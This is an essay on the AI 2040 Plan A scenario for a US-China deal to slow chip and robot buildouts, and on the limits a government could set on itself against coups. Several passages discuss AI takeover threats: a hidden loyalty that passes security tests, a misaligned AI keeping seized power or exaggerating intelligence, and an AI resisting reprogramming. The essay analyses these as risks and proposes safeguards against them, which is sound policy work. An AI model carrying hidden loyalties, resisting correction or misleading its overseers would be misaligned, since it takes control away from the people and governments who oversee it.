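*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes letting the robot buildout go ahead while trying to control its speed. The project's announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction." In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments make a deal at the end of the 2020s and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

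The deal starts with chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend on those two. Both governments would send auditors to those factories. They would find existing chips through customer records and the enormous power use of large data centers, then move them to licensed sites that each side could inspect. The scenario estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Monitoring equipment for the sites would take a year or two to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and each new data center would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent more after that.

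The plan covers robots because fast growth could start another arms race if one country grew faster than the other. The governments confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, partly so that all parties can monitor it. Similar zones in *AI 2027* existed to get around rules. Countries also limit growth to one doubling a year through *cap-and-trade*, in which a government sets a total and companies buy and sell permits to use part of it. Rodriguez and Cox describe these as permits for computing power, but a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes a cap on robots too, with production of robots and computing power each allowed to grow fourfold a year. The two limits may apply to different things, since robots could multiply faster than an economy that also includes houses and power lines.

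In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Demand from companies is so high that a permit costs around $200,000, nearly seven times the price of the $30,000 robot in Binder's example. Smuggling robots would therefore be very profitable, and governments would have to catch cheating by companies as well as by each other.

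A big advantage of capping all robots, rather than only military ones, is that inspectors don't have to decide which machines are weapons. But such a cap leaves a lot of room for breakout. A country with 80 million robots could convert 1.25 percent of them to get a million military robots, ten times the cap in the earlier example. If the total then grew fourfold in a year, factories would add an average of 20 million robots a month, and each month of delay in noticing a conversion would set the rival back 20 times as much as in the example.

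Chip tracking would cover the data centers that run factories and design weapons, but not necessarily the drones themselves, which can fly on a small onboard chip like the Nvidia module in Russia's V2U. Humanoids contain precision gearboxes from a fairly small number of suppliers, which inspectors might be able to track, but simple drones don't have such gearboxes.

### Destroying the other side's factories

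Plan A would address breakout by letting each country destroy what the other has built under the deal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that new data centers would have kill switches that both governments could use. In case someone tampers with the switches, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build in Canada, where the rival's army could easily reach them. Davidson adds in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that chip factories and robots would also have to be within the rival's reach, because otherwise robots could quickly rebuild everything.

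In theory, this solves the problem in the breakout example, because the rival doesn't need three months to convert its own factories if it can destroy the cheater's in an afternoon.

Davidson doubts that a government would destroy a cheating rival's industry, because it would expect to lose its own in return. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear strikes would therefore protect the cheater. By then the zones would contain most of the physical economy. He points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be vastly greater.

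His objection is even stronger for robots than for AI research. He has in mind a secret project that might produce superintelligence within a week, which could conceivably frighten a president into acting. A report that the other side had put guns on 1 percent of its warehouse robots probably wouldn't. A treaty whose only penalty for cheating would wreck both economies encourages small violations, and with this many robots, even a small violation would create a large army.

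One fix he suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would give AI the kind of power that people worried about takeover want to keep from it.

Kokotajlo calls the destruction mechanism a fail-safe and says the plan could go ahead without it, at greater risk. He argues that if the deal broke down, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centers anyway, and that using a kill switch would be less likely to start a world war. That seems right for a crisis that is already severe, but it doesn't address how a government should respond to the first 100,000 extra robots.

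Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks exposed data centers could make a crisis worse. Missile submarines are stabilizing because they survive an attack, so their owner can wait. A country whose most valuable industry is within its enemy's reach may feel it has to act first, even on a false alarm. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when both have governments of their own.

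### Whether the two governments would sign

The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040*, who largely endorses the plan, expects the robot cap to be its hardest part to negotiate and isn't sure an international cap is worth pursuing. No formula is obviously fair. China has about four times as many people as the United States but installs nine times as many industrial robots a year, so equal caps per person would shrink its lead. Washington would object to caps based on what each country already has, because they would preserve that lead. The two sides would also argue over what counts as a robot. The reviewer would leave robots out of the main deal and add them a year or two later, since the danger from robots starts small and grows.

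Chips might make a bargain possible, because the United States has the lead there. Under the deal Davidson describes, the US share of the world's AI computing power would fall from 80 percent to 35 percent by 2040, while China's would rise from 8 percent to 20 percent. In return, China could accept a tighter limit on robots. Davidson worries that if the deal collapsed, China would have caught up in AI and still have the stronger industry.

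*AI 2040 Plan A* expects Beijing to sign an agreement because it is behind, and falling behind becomes scarier as AI becomes more powerful, according to a passage quoted in *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi relays the opposite view, that China might accept equality but never a deal that locks in American superiority. He replies that many agreements looked impossible until both sides had enough to gain. Japan's history fits both views, since it signed a treaty in 1922 that kept its navy inferior and left when it thought it could do better.

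American companies may be as much of an obstacle to the plan as the Chinese government. The paper predicts that the leading AI companies will strongly oppose it, because it would make them publish their research and help competitors catch up. The paper doesn't explain how to overcome this opposition, since its scenario assumes that the American government chooses well.

### Whether they could check

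Critics also doubt that governments have the staff and skill to run such a system. CFE inspectors visited a manageable number of bases to look at truck-sized machines, while inspectors of an AI-run economy would face new factories every week. Kokotajlo answers in the Lawfare interview that the plan doesn't depend on a few regulators who may lack expertise or take bribes. Companies would have to publish what happens in their research data centers, so outside scientists and other governments could look for problems too. This works well for software research, where the records are most of what matters, but less well for robot factories, because someone still has to visit and check whether the published count matches the number of robots shipped.

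Chinese secrecy is a related worry. The proposal assumes that both sides will cheat as much as they can. It calculates that a country training AI on the hidden 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so the deal is meant to achieve its purpose within about that time. But a secret drone program would need much less computing power than superintelligence, and chip tracking could miss it entirely. The program would still need motors, batteries, explosives and somewhere to test, so ordinary spies and satellites might find it.

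The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, objects that AI is not a countable weapon. This is largely true of software, which is easy to copy and can't be seen by satellite. But Plan A limits chips, factories and robots, which can be counted. The objection is strongest against any treaty that distinguishes civilian from military robots, because a software update could convert a million civilian robots to military use overnight.

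Rodriguez and Cox quote Kokotajlo as saying the deal should look less like a nuclear treaty than like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in World War II, when officials who spied on each other still planned together constantly. Hundreds of American and Chinese officials would talk every day and adjust the rules as they went. This would suit robots better than a fixed ratio, which would quickly go out of date. But the wartime allies had a common enemy whose armies they could see. Washington and Beijing would have to be about as afraid of losing control of AI as those allies were of Germany. Kokotajlo argues that they should be, since a country's AI might turn on it, which its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do.

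The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, so even their highest estimate makes it four times as likely that no such deal happens. If Plan A does happen, Kokotajlo still gives roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Lawfare's host said in August that the estimate for Plan A had risen from 15 to 18 percent after an incident involving OpenAI's systems. A change that small within a month probably reflects how closely the authors follow the news more than it reflects the prospects of a treaty.

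### Talks between governments

The United States and China have made at least one commitment about AI and weapons. Their officials held a first formal round of talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was easy to make because neither government wanted to give that decision to a machine. It did not limit the number of any weapon.

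China has also proposed its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in July 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Brazil and ten African countries. The organization may shape how AI spreads in those countries, but Washington and Beijing are unlikely to use it to bargain over robot factories.

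A United Nations group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2023 the convention's members told the group to work out the elements of a possible agreement and report to their review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so one country can block a result. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks in New York, with Russia among the three against.

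The group's drafts would ban autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest, for example by limiting the targets, duration and area of an attack. Those rules could save a lot of civilians. But because they concern how an army uses a weapon, even a binding version would let a country build a billion robots that met the standard. Negotiators could add a limit on quantities later, but they would then face the problems of counting and conversion that the drafts now avoid.

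Since Plan A came out, Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order of steps. He now thinks the United States should regulate AI at home first and then invite China to do the same, partly because Chinese AI depends heavily on American progress and would slow down if that progress did. That reason doesn't apply to robots, because China's robot factories would keep running if the United States alone limited its own.

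## Limits a government could set on itself

A government that can't get a treaty may still have reasons to limit its robots. The AI that runs a robot army, the officers who command it, or the leader they answer to could turn it against the state.

So far, people have been the main protection against coups. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that democracies avoid coups partly because the party that loses an election expects decent treatment and has a reason to follow the rules. Democracies also depend on soldiers who would refuse to help overturn the result. If AI replaced most of those soldiers, whether the army refused would depend on how someone had trained its software.

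*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways to exploit this. A president or a general could replace people with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build in a hidden loyalty that passes every security test and takes effect after the army has deployed the robots. Or a few officials could deny others access to superhuman AI for strategy, hacking and weapons design until they were strong enough to seize power themselves. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so the robot force wouldn't have to be large. One reader of the paper adds that a plotter would have to trust AI to take power for him and would have few people to help control it, so misaligned AI could easily keep the power for itself. Precautions against coups and against AI takeover therefore overlap a good deal.

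Fear of a coup doesn't always lead to restraint, though. A ruler who distrusts his generals may want robots because they would replace the generals' soldiers. Legislators, judges and opposition parties have the best reasons to want limits, but in many countries they don't decide what the army buys.

### Fewer weapons, or different ones

A government could keep building factories but delay making weapons. By the earlier arithmetic, after three years it would need about eight months to catch up with a state that had spent half its output on arms. Plotters would have few armed robots to seize during those years, though hostile AI could still use the civilian ones. But when the government did order armed robots, it would probably do so in a crisis and order millions at once, and nobody would want to wait while inspectors checked them for hidden loyalties. The government could reduce that danger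 by making a few thousand robots of each design early and paying people to try to subvert them. This would cost very little and seems worth doing whatever else the government decides.

A government could also buy mainly defensive systems, such as interceptors and short-range guns that protect bases, but it would give up much of its ability to counterattack. The weapons that pose the least danger to its own citizens may also not be the ones that least threaten its rivals. Interceptors can't be used to arrest legislators, but enough of them would threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent. Ground robots could quickly occupy their own country's capital even if they had no ships to carry them across the Pacific.

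Shulman doubts that a country could keep AI out of its army altogether. He thinks that when there are thousands or millions of robots for every person, a military that doesn't depend on AI is "pretty close to just disarmament." A small human-operated force that protects the government at home would be much cheaper. If 100,000 soldiers each cost $150,000 a year, the total would be $15 billion, or 1.4 percent of the Senate committee's defense bill.

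These soldiers could guard ammunition stores, the places that send out software updates, and the legislature, though they couldn't defeat 100 million robots. Their weapons and radios would have to work without software that the same plotter could subvert. The soldiers would help most in the early years, when a plotter might control only a few battalions' worth of machines, and much less once robots could make their own ammunition.

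### Who can give the orders

A government could make it harder for one person to seize its whole robot army by dividing the command. Suppose a plotter has a 10 percent chance of seizing a single command. If the government splits the force into three commands, each with its own software and the same independent risk, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 percent. But the chance of losing at least one rises to 27 percent, which is acceptable only if the other two commands can stop the captured one.

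In practice, the commands might not be independent. If there is a 5 percent chance that one AI helped design every command's system and left the same back door in each, the chance of losing all the commands is at least 5 percent, however many there are. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Divided forces also tend to cooperate badly in war. Saudi Arabia has nonetheless kept its National Guard separate from its army for decades, partly as protection against a coup.

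Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. It would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters and start operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Some division of command may survive, because each service will also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Unified command poses little danger while drones need human crews and mechanics, but the headquarters could still exist when drones no longer need them.

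Policy on suppliers is more mixed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, directs agencies to buy AI from multiple vendors. It also directs them to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on or change it without the government's approval. This should make it harder for a company's owner to use a hidden back door, but it also removes a check on the president, because a company that objected to an unlawful use couldn't switch its system off.

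The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their AI (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Earlier that year, the Pentagon had taken coercive action against Anthropic for refusing to drop safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). But the Pentagon demanded that suppliers accept "any lawful use," which in principle leaves room for machines that refuse unlawful orders.

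Shulman wants military AI to refuse illegal orders, since human soldiers already have the same duty. It would also have to resist illegal reprogramming, or a coup plotter could remove its ability to refuse. He notes that in several Latin American crises, the president and the congress opposed each other and the army ended up choosing between them. The designers of an automated army would have to decide in advance what it should do in such a conflict.

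An AI that resists reprogramming whenever it judges the attempt illegal might also resist engineers who are trying to fix it. If its values were wrong, this safeguard against coups would help it take over. One answer is to require officials from different parties and a court to approve any reprogramming jointly, so that the AI only has to check for their approval. These officials and judges could still be corrupt or deadlocked, but people have much more experience choosing judges than checking an AI's understanding of the law.

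Shulman would require broad agreement, ideally from a supermajority, on what motivates these systems, as well as joint audits by rival factions. He compares this with the Federal Election Commission, which has members from both parties because neither would be a good referee alone.

Legislators could also vote on the size of the force. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, because many of the founders feared standing armies. Congress also sets the number of troops in each service every year, and it could set a number for armed robots in the same bill. This need not delay production. A separate debate on each large order would cause more delay, and in one month a rival whose output doubled every year would increase its output by about 6 percent.

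But legislators may want more robots than the president does. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended about $92 billion above the president's discretionary request for priorities that include munitions, drones and shipbuilding, although the bill's total almost exactly matched his request. A government may also go ahead without a vote. The new command needs legislation, but Vincent quotes a Pentagon memo under which the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

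### Restrictions on civilian robots

In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) examine what a criminal, a hostile state or a rogue AI could do by hijacking robots already working in American homes, streets and warehouses. They leave out robots that a rival country builds for its own army. They worry most about robots that move well, have dexterous hands and carry enough computing power to run AGI, because a single software update could turn millions of them into attackers. In one example, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to fuel tanks near the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other vehicles block the emergency services.

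They find few, if any, rules against dangerous combinations of abilities that would cost nothing, because the same abilities make robots useful. Their possible rules include:

- barring AGI from robots' control systems and using narrower AI trained for each task
- allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorized charging station
- limiting speed, reach and strength
- leaving out hands, sensors and computing power that a robot's job doesn't require
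- banning weapons on civilian robots

The ban on weapons would reduce economic output very little, but the other restrictions could together reduce it substantially. If restrictions lengthened the economy's doubling time from 12 months to 14, output after five years would be about 39 percent lower than without them. Vermeer and colleagues also expect some companies to design robots that meet the wording of a ban but defeat its purpose, and they doubt that inspections could keep up with so many machines.

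Most of these rules would protect a country from hijackers much better than they would protect its rival from that country. Requiring software updates to be made by cable, for example, would stop an attacker from reprogramming a robot by radio while it works. But if robots recharge every night, whoever controls the charging stations could still reprogram nearly all of them within a day, and a government could order the stations' owners to do it.

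Restricting general-purpose robots also conflicts with postponing weapons production. A country that waits to arm is relying on capacity it can later convert to military use, and a robot without hands or spare computing power is much less useful to an army.

### Rules on human judgment

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The January 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It also requires realistic testing and, with some exceptions, approval from senior officials before formal development begins. An official quoted by Breaking Defense said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

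Under *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the archive AGORA reproduces, officials approve a type of weapon, but the directive doesn't limit how many copies the military can then buy. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so a commander could exercise judgment once and release ten thousand drones. Even a rule that did require it wouldn't keep the number of drones small. A person who approved one strike a minute for eight hours would approve 480, so about 21,000 of the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty in the US military could approve ten million strikes in a day.

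Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed schedule. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision and asked how Hegseth would reduce them if the revision shortened testing or weakened human judgment. The update was due in early September, but it isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued it. The 2023 version applies until a new one replaces it.

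A defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would put the human-judgment rule into law. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it chose its targets. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Good records would help investigators find out who had given an illegal order. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the bill's autonomy rules set no limit on quantity. In the summer, it was unclear whether Congress would pass those rules, and the House committee's version left more to the Pentagon.

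China has published no comparable directive for its own army. Its 2018 position paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva counted a weapon as a lethal autonomous weapon only if it could kill, acted without people throughout the mission, couldn't be stopped, struck indiscriminately and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. A drone that its operators can switch off doesn't meet that definition. The paper doesn't limit the number of weapons either. The Chinese army may have stricter internal rules, but a foreign government can't rely on rules it hasn't seen.

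### If the rival starts mass production

If the president learns that China has begun mass-producing combat robots, the limits most likely to stay in place are those that reduce military strength only slightly.

| Limit | Cost in military strength | Would it survive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Postponing weapons | High if the rival is close | Only with a long lead |
| Buying only defensive systems | High in a long war | Probably not |
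| Human approval of every strike | High where the enemy jams radios | Probably not |
| A legislated cap on armed robots | Depends on the number | Legislators would probably raise it |
| Separate commands | Moderate | Doubtful |
| Less capable civilian robots | Moderate, through slower growth | Doubtful |
| Several suppliers | Low | Probably |
| A small human force guarding key sites | Low | Probably |
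| Joint audits of military AI | Low if they are fast | Only if they don't hold up deployment |
| Machines that refuse illegal orders | Very low | Probably, if already installed |

Officials in a hurry might drop even a cheap safeguard. If the factory had to wait a month for auditors to check each design, officials would be tempted to waive the audit. The factory could instead start production during the audit and withhold the robots' activation codes until the design passes. That would delay the first robots by up to a month, but the army would then receive a month's output at once.

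The report could also be wrong, as the estimates of Soviet missiles were. A leader who wanted a loyal robot army for use at home would have a reason to exaggerate the threat, and a misaligned AI that analyzed the intelligence could exaggerate it too. A legislature could decide in advance what evidence would lift each limit, and require that people be able to check that evidence without relying on the AI that would run the new weapons. It could also lift a limit in stages, for example by approving 100,000 robots immediately and a million only after confirmation. Lifting limits this way would delay the buildup if the report were true, so it suits a country with a long lead.

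A visible limit might also stop the rival from starting to build. Suppose that in the game with the 50 percent threshold, Beijing puts the chance that Washington will hold at 40 percent, and then Washington adopts a limit. If a government that meant to hold would adopt one 90 percent of the time, and a government that meant to build would adopt one as a bluff 30 percent of the time, Beijing's estimate should rise to 67 percent, which is above the threshold. If bluffing were so easy that a government that meant to build would do it 80 percent of the time, the estimate would rise only to 43 percent, and Beijing would still build.

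Self-restraint has a serious weakness as a way to prevent an arms race. Most of the limits that a frightened president would keep require little sacrifice, so a government that planned to attack could adopt them too. Machines that refuse illegal orders might prevent a coup in Washington, but an order to attack China could be legal under American law.

Limits on transport may reassure a rival while weakening a country's defenses less than limits on robots would. Ground robots need ships to cross an ocean, and satellites can count ships. A country that built millions of ground robots but no more landing ships would lose little ability to defend its own territory, and its rival could see that an invasion was still impossible. This would work less well around Taiwan, because small drones with enough range could fly across the strait, China could carry robots on civilian ferries, and the United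 States would need long-range weapons and ships to help defend the island.
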